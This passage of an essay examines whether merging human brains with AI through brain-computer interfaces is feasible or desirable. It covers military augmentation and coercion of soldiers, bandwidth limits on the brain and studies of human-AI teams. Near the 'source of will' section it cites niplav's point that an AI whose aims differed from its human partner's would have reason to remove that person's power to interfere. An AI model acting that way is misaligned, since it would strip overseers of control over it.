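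American officials have acted on suspicion of this kind. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote that China had experimented on its own soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced abilities. He published no evidence. A year later the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes, citing work on "purported brain-control weaponry". The word "purported" suggests the department wasn't certain the weapons existed.

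Fear might push states beyond export controls to the use of force. Sharp (2022), in a law article, argues that a person working with an advanced BCI could legally count as a weapon capable of an armed attack, and examines whether a state could lawfully use force to stop a rival from developing one. Most international lawyers reject preventive attacks on distant threats. Still, a government that expected such an attack would have another reason to keep its programme secret, and the secrecy would make its rivals more suspicious.

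### Vinge's claim that bans fail

In his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that no ban could prevent the development of machines more intelligent than humans. He thought every advance in automation brought such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing it would only guarantee that someone else developed it first. His argument was about machines, but he also expected people to amplify their own intelligence with computers and thought this an easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone. If his argument is sound, it also applies to neural enhancement.

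The claim is false as a general rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in the same year as the essay, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, when both the United States and China were developing lasers that could do so. Dozens of countries that could build nuclear weapons have not built them.

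Other cases support Vinge's argument. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then ran an enormous secret programme in breach of it for almost twenty years. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention against them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including all five that had them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was agreed.

Bans seem to last best when the weapon adds little to what an army already has. Generals did not much need blinding lasers or nerve gas, since they could kill the same soldiers by other means. States could perhaps also agree to do without a headset that helped a drone operator react slightly faster. But an implant that made engineers, analysts and officers much more intelligent would, like the computer, help with nearly everything a state does. It is hard to think of a treaty that has kept states away from anything so broadly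 useful. So Vinge's claim is stronger for the kind of merger that Musk and Altman want than for the devices that armies might have soon.

States may find it easier to agree on narrower rules than on a complete ban. They might agree, for instance, never to implant a soldier without consent. They would give up less military advantage than under a complete ban, though compliance would be no easier to inspect. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, discusses how states could take up the subject through export controls and the existing talks on autonomous weapons.

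### What China, the United States and Europe are doing

China has the most explicit industrial policy. In the summer of 2025 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other bodies issued a plan for the BCI industry, calling for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three world-class companies by 2030. The plan prioritizes medicine but also covers consumer products and safety monitoring in dangerous jobs such as mining. That October the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed BCIs among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. National ethics guidelines from 2024 also allow researchers, under strict supervision, to explore enhancement of healthy people with devices that regulate attention and memory.

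The industrial plan is civilian, but the industry would also supply a military programme. Foreign governments may therefore react to the plan almost as they would to a military one, whatever its intended purpose.

The United States has more openly spent public money on research for soldiers. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal study of weapons controlled through a BCI, refers to N3, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. From 2019, N3 funded six teams to build interfaces that would need no surgery, so that able-bodied troops could use them, for example to control drones. Koecke also cites a 2021 Commerce Department request for public comments on whether to restrict exports of BCIs.

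Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports on a more recent project, in which the US Air Force is paying $1.2 million to study whether headphones fitted with electrodes, made by the consumer company Neurable, can track its members' mental fitness. The project is small, at about one two-hundredth of what Merge Labs raised at its launch, and the headphones would measure performance without improving it.

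The clearest early statement in Europe was "Human Augmentation: The Dawn of a New Paradigm" (2021), a joint study by the British defence ministry's concepts and doctrine centre and the German armed forces' planning office. It urged defence planners to think of the person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft, that technology could upgrade. The study argued that countries might have to develop augmentation or surrender influence, prosperity and security to those that did, and that governments should listen to ethicists and the public but not leave the decision to them. It did not set official policy in either country, but it shows that military planners in two democracies had adopted Vinge's reasoning before any device existed that would give an army an advantage.

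In December 2020 the French defence ministry's ethics committee approved research on augmenting soldiers, including with implants, but ruled out changes that would weaken a soldier's free will or hinder a return to civilian life. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said France had no plans for invasive augmentation but had to prepare for a world in which others had fewer scruples. Her statement leaves open what France would do if others went ahead.

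It is uncertain how far any of this has gone beyond the laboratory. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026) describes military laboratories as actively exploring ways to enhance soldiers, including by linking operators' brains directly to uncrewed systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, in its introduction to Gielas's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025), says that the United States and China are already field-testing BCIs. There is no public evidence that any army has gone well beyond field tests by issuing BCIs to ordinary units to enhance soldiers and relying on them in battle. The BCIs on sale are weak, which makes a large secret lead unlikely, though secret programmes are hard to rule out.

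Some writers call for faster progress without waiting for such evidence. The researcher Łukasz Kamieński argues that democracies must start putting research on brain stimulation to practical use, according to *“Neurotech” research capable of creating an edge on the battlefield*, from CERL, an ethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. *Human, Machine, War*, which Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie edited for the US Air Force's university press, is subtitled "How the Mind-Tech Nexus Will Win Future Wars". By contrast, Gielas, in *Soldier Enhancement through Brain–Computer Interfaces*, warns against armies adopting the technology before researchers have examined its safety and security.

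A state that fears falling behind can buy more autonomous drones instead of enhancing its soldiers. At a workshop for a 2025 study of military enhancement, some participants came to think that improving a military capability beyond a certain point might mean removing the human altogether.

### Pilots and stimulants

A civilian who refuses an enhancement may lose a job. A soldier usually can't resign at will, lives with the people who will judge the refusal, and has sworn to obey lawful orders. Armies have also long given soldiers drugs to improve their performance.

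The US Air Force has issued dextroamphetamine, a stimulant that pilots call "go pills", for long missions. It stopped in the early 1990s and resumed a few years later. In the years after 2001, pilots signed a consent form under which taking the pills was voluntary. The arrangement was still close to direct coercion, because if a pilot declined when the pills seemed necessary, the commander could judge that pilot unfit for the mission on a flight surgeon's advice.

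The Air Force could reasonably argue that a pilot who has been awake for twenty hours is dangerous whether or not they have signed a consent form, and that a commander who grounds that pilot is not necessarily punishing them. But this defence depends on the pilot being impaired. Suppose that most pilots in a squadron have an implant that cuts their reaction time by a fifth. A pilot without one is as quick as any pilot was ten years earlier, but planners may by then have designed the missions for implanted crews. The commander could use the same argument to call the unaugmented pilot unfit, only because the standard had risen.

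Pilots also had reason to doubt the pills. In April 2002 two American F-16 pilots in Afghanistan bombed Canadian troops who were on a training exercise, killing four. Their lawyers argued that the stimulants might have impaired the pilots' judgement, but the Air Force denied this. A pilot who accepts an enhancer may be held responsible for what happens under its influence.

This problem would be worse for a weapon wired to the brain. Koecke compares two designs and finds that one leaves doubt about how much control the soldier keeps over the decision to fire. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see difficult questions about criminal liability and the responsibility of commanders. Some soldiers might refuse an implant because they want to be sure that any killing they answer for was their own decision.

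### The comparison with vaccine mandates

Armies order their members to accept some medical interventions. The US Defense Department made vaccination against Covid-19 mandatory in August 2021 and discharged more than 8,000 people who refused, before Congress made it drop the mandate. An earlier order to take the anthrax vaccine also led to punishments and discharges, until a federal court blocked the order in 2004 because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for that use.

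Supporters of compulsory enhancement could argue that a soldier who refuses an implant may endanger the rest of the unit by failing to notice an ambush, just as one who refuses a vaccine may endanger it by spreading infection. This argument is stronger than any that a civilian employer has, because other people may die when a sentry declines an implant, whereas a law firm may lose some business when a lawyer does.

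Requiring soldiers to have the device would differ from a vaccine mandate in two important ways. A vaccine protects a unit just as well if the enemy is vaccinated too, whereas much of the benefit of faster reactions in combat comes from being faster than the enemy. If both armies used the device, each would have operated on thousands of healthy people and might be no safer than before. Second, a government can withdraw a vaccine mandate and reinstate the people it discharged, but it can't return a soldier's brain to its original state after surgery accepted under orders.

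### Pressure without an order

Most of the pressure on soldiers to augment might come without any order. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) collected 62 ethical issues that AI and human enhancement could raise for armed forces from 33 specialists in eight countries. The specialists scored the issues anonymously, then 20 of the specialists met in Boston to debate the top issues and 12 issues made the final list. The group expected coercion and consent to become pressing in five to ten years.

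The group thought debate had focused too much on mandates and too little on influence short of coercion. Other members of a unit may press a soldier, openly or subtly, to accept an enhancement. Soldiers who decline may fear for their promotion, lose desirable assignments, or seem disloyal or badly prepared. A soldier's safety also depends on whether comrades will take risks to provide cover, so a reputation for letting the unit down could be dangerous.

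This pressure might appear first in special forces. Gielas notes in *Wounds and Vulnerabilities* that some people predict American special operations troops will be early adopters of BCIs. These troops are volunteers who compete for a small number of places. If candidates with implants kept coming first, a selection board would hardly need to require them, and those who declined would return to their old regiments.

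Hereth and colleagues also describe a less obvious way that refusing enhancement could harm soldiers. Some future enhancement might protect soldiers from post-traumatic stress, perhaps by dulling their emotional response to killing. If it were optional, an army might spend less on treating trauma, reasoning that soldiers who declined prevention had given up their claim to treatment. Veterans' agencies might even make certain enhancements a condition of later treatment. A soldier who wanted to keep feeling the normal horror at killing would then have to cope with any resulting trauma without their help.

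The army would keep its power over a soldier who accepted the enhancement. The group expected that commanders might change an implant's software without the soldier's consent, on grounds of military necessity. At the end of service, the army might require the implant to be removed or deactivated for security reasons. Someone who had spent ten years with an additional sense would experience its loss as a disability. A soldier's consent at nineteen would have to cover both the software changes and this loss.

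These are informed predictions that have not yet been tested against any army's experience. The workshop took place in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Neuralink had implanted its device in anyone. Most of the participants came from the humanities and social sciences. The mechanisms are familiar from ordinary military life, however. The Royal Australian Air Force reached a similar view, and warns on a page for its members that military environments could increase implicit or explicit coercion.

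### Soldiers' human rights

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, examines how existing law applies to these technologies in *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (2026). He considers thought-controlled weapons, direct links between brains and the consequences of enhancing soldiers' brains. The book has prompted a series of posts at West Point, the US military academy, collected on the Lieber Institute's *Emerging Technologies* page. One of them, "Still Human?", discusses BCIs and human rights law.

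Human rights law still applies to people after they enlist. In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention covers soldiers as well as civilians, although courts may take account of the special demands of military life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without free consent, so a country bound by the covenant can't lawfully order its soldiers into a trial of an experimental implant.

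This protection weakens once regulators have approved an implant and thousands of patients use it, because fitting one is then no longer an experiment. Soldiers are also more likely to need protection by that stage. They then have to rely on the right to private life, which covers bodily integrity, but European states may limit that right where necessary for national security. It is unclear how much a court would allow on that ground. It might well let a state require air-traffic controllers to wear a removable headset but reject compulsory brain surgery.

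Freedom of thought offers stronger protection because international law allows no exceptions to the right to hold private thoughts. A device that read or altered a soldier's beliefs would probably violate this right, while one that only sharpened eyesight might not. The UN Secretary-General has recommended that states prohibit compulsory neurotechnology in the administration of justice (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026), but the recommendation is not binding and does not cover military service.

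Another legal theory would weaken the soldier's position. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* discusses the view that a soldier with implanted electrodes becomes part of the weapon system, because the two are so hard to separate. The theory concerns the law on reviewing weapons, and soldiers would still be people with rights. But an army that classed an implant as part of a weapon would have an excuse to control when the soldier could switch it off, have it repaired or leave the service.

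All these rights protect soldiers better from forced enhancement than from being passed over for refusing it. Courts are unlikely to order an army to promote someone or send them on a particular mission, so the informal penalties that Hereth and colleagues describe would mostly remain lawful.

### How the rivalry could reach civilians

No government is known to have urged healthy civilians to adopt BCIs to increase national strength. What follows is therefore conjecture, based on what governments have done with other technologies.

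Subsidies are the most likely route, since China already supports its BCI industry. Nobody would have to accept a subsidy for buyers, but it could leave people who decline worse off. In the earlier example of ten applicants for one job, only two found the enhancement worth its price of 15. If the government paid 8 of the 15, each of the ten would gain by enhancing. Someone who still declined would have a 2.7% chance of getting the job, down from 6.25%, and their taxes would help pay for their rivals' implants.

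Governments have also turned to schools when they feared a rival's lead. In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching in the name of national security. A government that believed young brains adapt best to implants might reason the same way, and parents would then decide for children too young to decline. Public resistance could prevent this. In 2019 a primary school in the Chinese city of Jinhua had pupils wear headbands that monitored their attention, and local officials suspended the practice after an outcry. The headbands only took measurements, and parents would presumably object more to surgery.

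Appeals to national productivity might put more pressure on people to augment than money would. The British and German planners already listed prosperity beside security among the things a country could lose. If politicians described augmented workers as a contribution to the nation's defence, people who declined could be accused of disloyalty, as Hereth and colleagues expect to happen in military units. Laws protecting them would also become harder to pass, because each protection would seem to help the rival country.

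The pressure to augment might equally stay within a small group. An army needs a few thousand pilots, analysts and special forces, and a government that needs quick results may gain more from buying computing power than from persuading millions of reluctant citizens to have surgery. It would have good reason to press everyone to augment only if people merged with AI could do something for the country that AI alone could not.

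## Limits that a human brain puts on a merged system

AI developers can make the AI half of a merged system faster, copy it or replace it with a better model, but the human half stays roughly as it evolved. If the AI has to wait for the brain at every important step, the whole system may run far more slowly than autonomous AI. People who merged would then still fall behind AI, and the pressure on everyone else to join them would do little to improve safety.

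### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk thinks the main obstacle is getting thoughts out of the brain quickly enough. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that AI could communicate at trillions of bits per second, while a person manages only bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a few words, and that the conversation would be "like talking to a tree" for it. Musk expected Neuralink's users to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within about five years.

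Musk also saw a possible drawback to faster communication. Because speech is slow, people have to work out what matters most before they say it. He expected faster communication to become more verbose, as software did when computers gained memory. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory, so he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. He still wanted the extra speed, but by his reasoning a thousandfold rise in the data rate might convey much less than a thousand times as much meaning.

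### How fast present interfaces are

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026 several participants in Neuralink's trials could control a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse. Some typed 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and the company hopes to reach 140, a conversational speed. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that the UC Davis speech implant averaged 56 words per minute over more than 3,800 hours of home use. Devices that need no surgery can be much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, average rates with the Brainfingers device were below 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 with the mouse.

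Paradromics' *Think Fast* puts the rate of its Connexus implant at over 200 bits per second, more than 20 times what Neuralink first reported. Slides from Paradromics (2026) give averages of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second for two sheep with implants in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The company chose sound because it can deliver information faster than the implant can record it, so the test measures the capacity of the device. It can't show how fast a person could produce information to send, because the sheep were only listening.

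Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first human user, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to speak to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. The implant benefits her greatly, but she still speaks one sentence at a time.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. By the same conversion, the UC Davis implant runs at just under 5 bits per second, and Neuralink's target of 140 words per minute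 would be about 12.

| Activity or device | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers, moving a cursor | 0.3–0.5 |
| UC Davis speech implant, 56 words per minute | 4.7 |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Neuralink cursor, fastest participants | over 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
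| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Paradromics implant in sheep | over 200 |

The figures come from different kinds of tests, so small differences between them mean little. "About 10" loosely summarizes human rates that range from 5 to 50. But even at 50 bits per second, a person would need only 1/20,000 of the megabit channel Musk hoped for.

### Why a faster channel does not speed up thinking

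Zheng and Meister's analysis of blindfolded speedcubing suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit on a typist's speed. In this event, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In one record attempt, the competitor took in the arrangement, worth about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds. That is 11.8 bits per second in a phase that makes little demand on the hands. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as solving it. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying should take much less time.

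People often feel that they think far faster than they can speak, which Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion". People have thoughts one at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. But a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in a given second, so it seems as if they could have all of them at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that Elon Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second whatever he implanted.

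These measurements don't settle the matter, because they all come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open whether the brain contains a faster, unmeasured stream of plans or meanings. But a better recording of the brain would also pick up words that a person considered and rejected, and movements they prepared and cancelled. An AI that acted on all of these would respond sooner, but would often do things the person hadn't decided to do. For a signal to count as someone's own decision, the person has to select and confirm it, and a wider channel does little to speed that up. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, and smaller gains later.

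Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, largely agrees about speed, although the company sells high-capacity implants. Angle's paper *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits per second for human tasks and concludes that the mind may limit the body more than the reverse. By comparison, describing a person's posture from 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits per second. Angle still gives two reasons to build fast implants. First, reading a slow signal accurately can require a very detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs many pixels to capture a number plate of a few characters. Second, people want to see and move for themselves, and a blind person may not accept a spoken description of their children's faces as a substitute for seeing them. These benefits are good reasons for patients to want the implants, but they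 would not help a healthy person keep pace with AI.

Information would also have to flow from the AI to the person, who must understand a proposal before judging it. People read at roughly 28 to 45 bits per second. Jiang doubts that a device could install a skill such as playing the piano, because one pianist's brain activity would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts directly into the brain. If it could, people might skip the reading, but they would still need time to decide what to do with the information.

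### The cost of waiting for a person

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate. Let *h* be the human share of the time a job originally took, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Amdahl's law then gives

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

An engineering project that used to take 100 hours might include 5 hours of human judgement that nobody has automated, so *h* is 0.05. If AI does the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 57 minutes and the whole project takes 5.95 hours. This is 16.8 times faster than before, but the AI is idle for 84% of that time while the human works. If an enhancement halved the human time, the project would be 29 times faster than it was without AI. An autonomous AI that also did the human's part 100 times faster would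 finish in one hour.

A better interface would speed up only the typing and reading, which take perhaps one of the human's 5 hours, with the other four spent thinking. A perfect interface that eliminated that hour would raise the speedup from 16.8 to about 20, but the merged system would still take almost five times as long as the autonomous AI.

Better AI would widen the gap. If *s* rose to 1,000, the autonomous AI would finish in six minutes, while the original merged system would still need just over five hours. With *h* at 0.05, no improvement in the AI can give that system more than a 20-fold speedup, because the five human hours remain.

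The AI could work on other projects while it waited, but its human partner would still need 5 hours for each one. A firm could run more projects at once by employing more people, but no project would finish sooner. The delay would be tolerable where deadlines are generous, but a serious handicap in a cyberattack, in a battle, or in trading against a rival that reacts in seconds.

The calculation also assumes that autonomous AI does the work as well as the merged system. Five hours of human judgement are worth waiting for if they prevent a disastrous mistake, so the result depends heavily on how well human-AI teams perform. *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, a 2017 article in The Conversation, considers what the brain would contribute. It appeared shortly after Musk proposed merging as a way for people to avoid irrelevance. The article accepts that people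 could at first fill gaps in an AI's abilities, for instance by making decisions that depend on subtle context. It imagines an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces. Criminals might fool the software with tiny changes in appearance that would not fool the guard. But software keeps improving while the brain stays the same, so there is less and less reason to include a person. AI has already closed many of the gaps that existed in 2017.

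### How long a one-off gain would last

An enhancement might make the human part of the system more capable as well as quicker to communicate, but this gain would happen only once, while AI kept improving. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav points out that if a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising AI, that advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

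If AI doubles in ability every *D* months, it needs log₂(*k*) doublings to cancel a *k*-fold human gain. The enhancement therefore buys

*D* × log₂(*k*) months.

If the doubling time is three months, which is fast but in line with some recent measurements, a twofold gain lasts three months, a fourfold gain lasts six months, and a sixteenfold gain lasts a year. If the doubling time is a year, a fourfold gain lasts two years.

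The same formula applies if AI is already ahead. Suppose it is eight times as capable as an unaided person. A fourfold enhancement reduces that lead to a factor of two, but six months later the AI is eight times ahead again. Five years at three months per doubling is 20 doublings, so someone with a five-year-old implant would need a new one about a million times better to regain their original position relative to AI. Sparrow worried that people would fall behind others with newer implants, but on these numbers even people with the newest implants would be falling behind AI.

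AI progress could slow down, and ability is not a single quantity that doubles at regular intervals. If AI stopped improving at about the human level, an enhancement could keep people ahead for as long as the pause lasted. But Musk's case for merging assumes that AI will go far beyond humans, in which case it would eventually overtake anyone whose enhancement gave them a fixed gain.

### Shulman's case for better early decisions

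Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), he argues that the enhancements on offer would not let people keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most mental work, for more than "a few weeks or months". By then, AI would be speeding up AI research while human brains stayed much the same. As doubling times shrank, a gain that looked like six months might last much less. A human-AI "cyborg" would become, in effect, an AI system with a person attached.

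Shulman still thinks enhancement could be useful. If enough people had it before AGI arrived, they might make better decisions at the start, above all by aligning the first AGI systems, which means making sure they pursue what people actually want. A lead of a few months could then have lasting effects even after it disappeared. BCIs might also let the leaders of the United States and China each check whether the other was telling the truth about an AGI treaty.

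On this view, enhancement would matter most for a few AI researchers and political leaders. An accountant who got an implant to keep a job would make none of the decisions Shulman has in mind, so competition could push millions of people into surgery without making anyone safer. The enhancement would also have to come before AGI, and Shulman thought in 2023 that people would probably get little out of it by then. Even if it came in time, it might not improve safety, because, as niplav notes, people who are making AI more powerful could use the same implants.

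Shulman sees little value in BCIs as a direct way of controlling AI. Giving an AI access to human brains would be reckless if people didn't trust it, and an AI they did trust would understand their wishes from ordinary speech. Shulman also thinks human thinking speed is a tighter limit than communication bandwidth, a point Zheng and Meister later argued in more detail.

### Hanson on chips in the brain

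The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an implant would protect people's jobs. Bryan Johnson's company Kernel was working on a chip to boost intelligence, and the sociologist James Hughes hoped that people would extend their brains with AI and keep it under their control. Both men wanted an alternative to a future in which machines do all the work. In his response to them, *No Third AI Way* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls that alternative "mostly a false hope".

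Hanson's argument depends on whether ordinary brains do any important tasks better than artificial hardware. If such tasks exist, people can earn a living from them. Otherwise, it hardly matters whether the hardware is in a skull or in a distant data centre. People grow slowly and are fragile and expensive, whereas factories can make more hardware quickly, and Hanson expected it eventually to run much faster than a brain and use much less energy.

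Suppose an AI system earns a firm $1,000 a day on its own and $1,100 with a person connected through an implant. The firm will pay that person at most $100 a day, even if the implant makes them ten times as productive, because it can earn the first $1,000 without them. If the firm loses business while the AI waits for the person's answers, adding the person may reduce its earnings.

The one exception Hanson allows is that governments, with strong enough global coordination, could reserve certain jobs for humans even if machines were much better at them. But such a law could protect unaugmented people too, so the exception gives nobody a reason to get an implant. Hanson's argument is about productivity, and there may be other reasons to keep a person involved. Voters might insist on human judges, for example, even if AI reached better verdicts for less money.

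### Closer integration

Advocates might answer that all these arguments picture a person and a machine passing messages back and forth, whereas a true merger would have no such boundary. Musk told Wait But Why that the AI could become a further layer of the mind. A person whose AI solved a problem would then feel that they had solved it themselves, much as people say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry". (The limbic system is a set of brain structures involved in emotion and basic drives.)

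However, a feeling of unity would not remove the delay. If the AI layer waits for the slower layers to agree, Amdahl's law still applies. If it doesn't wait, it works much like autonomous AI, and the person experiences the results as their own thoughts.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) makes the same choice explicit in a simple model. The machine can add any amount of processing power, but Kitamura assumes that the brain itself must do whatever processing makes a person's consent genuine, and that it can't exchange information with the machine faster than its own capacity allows. These assumptions put a fixed ceiling on the decisions that are truly the person's, and AI, which grows exponentially, passes it. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it isn't evidence about real brains.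 Still, advocates would have to reject one of those assumptions to avoid this result.

Kitamura's own solution is to add organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Surgeons might one day connect them to a person's brain. In the model, Kitamura sets no upper limit on how much tissue surgeons could add, but assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the person's identity. A hybrid of organoids and a machine interface would need less tissue for the same total capacity. But extra neurons would not necessarily speed up decisions. The brain already has tens of billions of them and, as Zheng and Meister stress, nobody can explain why it needs so many to produce 10 bits per second.

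### Brain emulation and genetic enhancement

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the speed limit. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software, and could then copy it or speed it up. The emulation might keep the person's values while thinking as fast as the hardware allowed, and niplav suggests that such minds could gain time to work on aligning AI. Shulman thinks emulation would probably be far more powerful than any BCI.

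Emulation would probably come too late to keep people level with the first AGI, though. Shulman expects advanced AGI to develop the technology quickly, but that AGI would have to exist first. Researchers trying to develop emulation before AGI might use what they learn about parts of the brain to build AGI before they could emulate anyone. Emulation also isn't a merger in the sense used here, since it leaves no living brain in the system. The person whose brain was scanned might survive, but would think no faster than before.

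Genetic enhancement keeps the brain biological, but Musk and Shulman both object that it would take decades to have an effect. Shulman also doubts that large gains are possible in adults, because much of the variation in human mental ability arises during early brain development.

### People who set goals

The best reply to the Amdahl's law objection gives the human much less to do. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people might serve as a "source of will". The cortex, which does the planning, is much more intelligent than the limbic system but works mostly to satisfy it. AI might likewise be far more intelligent than people but work towards what they want.

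If the person in the engineering example spends five minutes setting a goal and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project takes about 65 minutes, compared with 60 for autonomous AI. That is close enough for most purposes, but the relative gap grows as AI improves. At 1,000 times the original speed, the project takes 11 minutes with the person and 6 without. Checking the work would also widen the gap. An hour's review would nearly double the 65-minute project and make the 11-minute one more than six times as long, so the person would be constantly tempted to check less.

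Another weakness in Musk's comparison with the brain is that the cortex can't live without the rest of the body, whereas an AI could continue without the person whose goals it served. As niplav points out, an AI whose aims differed from that person's would have a reason to remove their power to interfere. An implant would not make the AI willing to serve people, so it would have to be willing beforehand.

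If AI followed instructions, few people would need an implant to direct it. Zheng and Meister observe that most paralysed people can hear and speak, and could operate a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if the robot predicted what they were likely to want. A healthy person could give an AI goals in the same way. Someone who declined an implant would take perhaps a minute longer to explain what they wanted, but would have almost as much control over the AI as someone who had merged with it.

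## Human and AI teams compared with AI alone

An AI that waits for a person at important steps loses time, as Amdahl's law shows, so the wait is worthwhile only if the person improves the result. No merged people exist yet, so nobody can compare them with autonomous AI. But researchers have tested many teams of a person and an AI working on the same task, and some of these studies also show how the AI would have done alone.

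### Helping people and beating AI

Many studies test only whether AI helps people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray without AI. In the other, AI sorted the X-rays into those that needed two radiologists and those that needed only one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups and the radiologists who used AI had less reading to do.

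This is strong evidence that radiologists should use AI. But the study had no third group whose X-rays AI read alone. With the same rate of false alarms, AI alone might have caught 75% of cancers, which would mean the radiologists improved the results, or 85%, which would mean they made them worse. Someone considering an implant to keep up with AI needs to know which is true, though a hospital that must have a doctor read every X-ray may not.

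### Chess

Chess players have the longest experience of working with machines that can beat them. In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of the chess supercomputer Hydra and grandmasters who had computers of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the win to their skill at directing the computers towards the positions that most needed study.

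The advantage didn't last, because chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled one of the best programs usually chose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game now ends in a draw. People could improve on the programs only while the programs had weaknesses that people could recognise.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

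In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

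The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the teams beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the teams did 0.54 worse than the AI. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both, and the participants came from the same pool.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
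| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then

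(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*,

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a correct answer. The hotel-review result would follow if people corrected 20% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled 13% of its correct answers. The bird result would follow if they corrected 76% and spoiled 5%.

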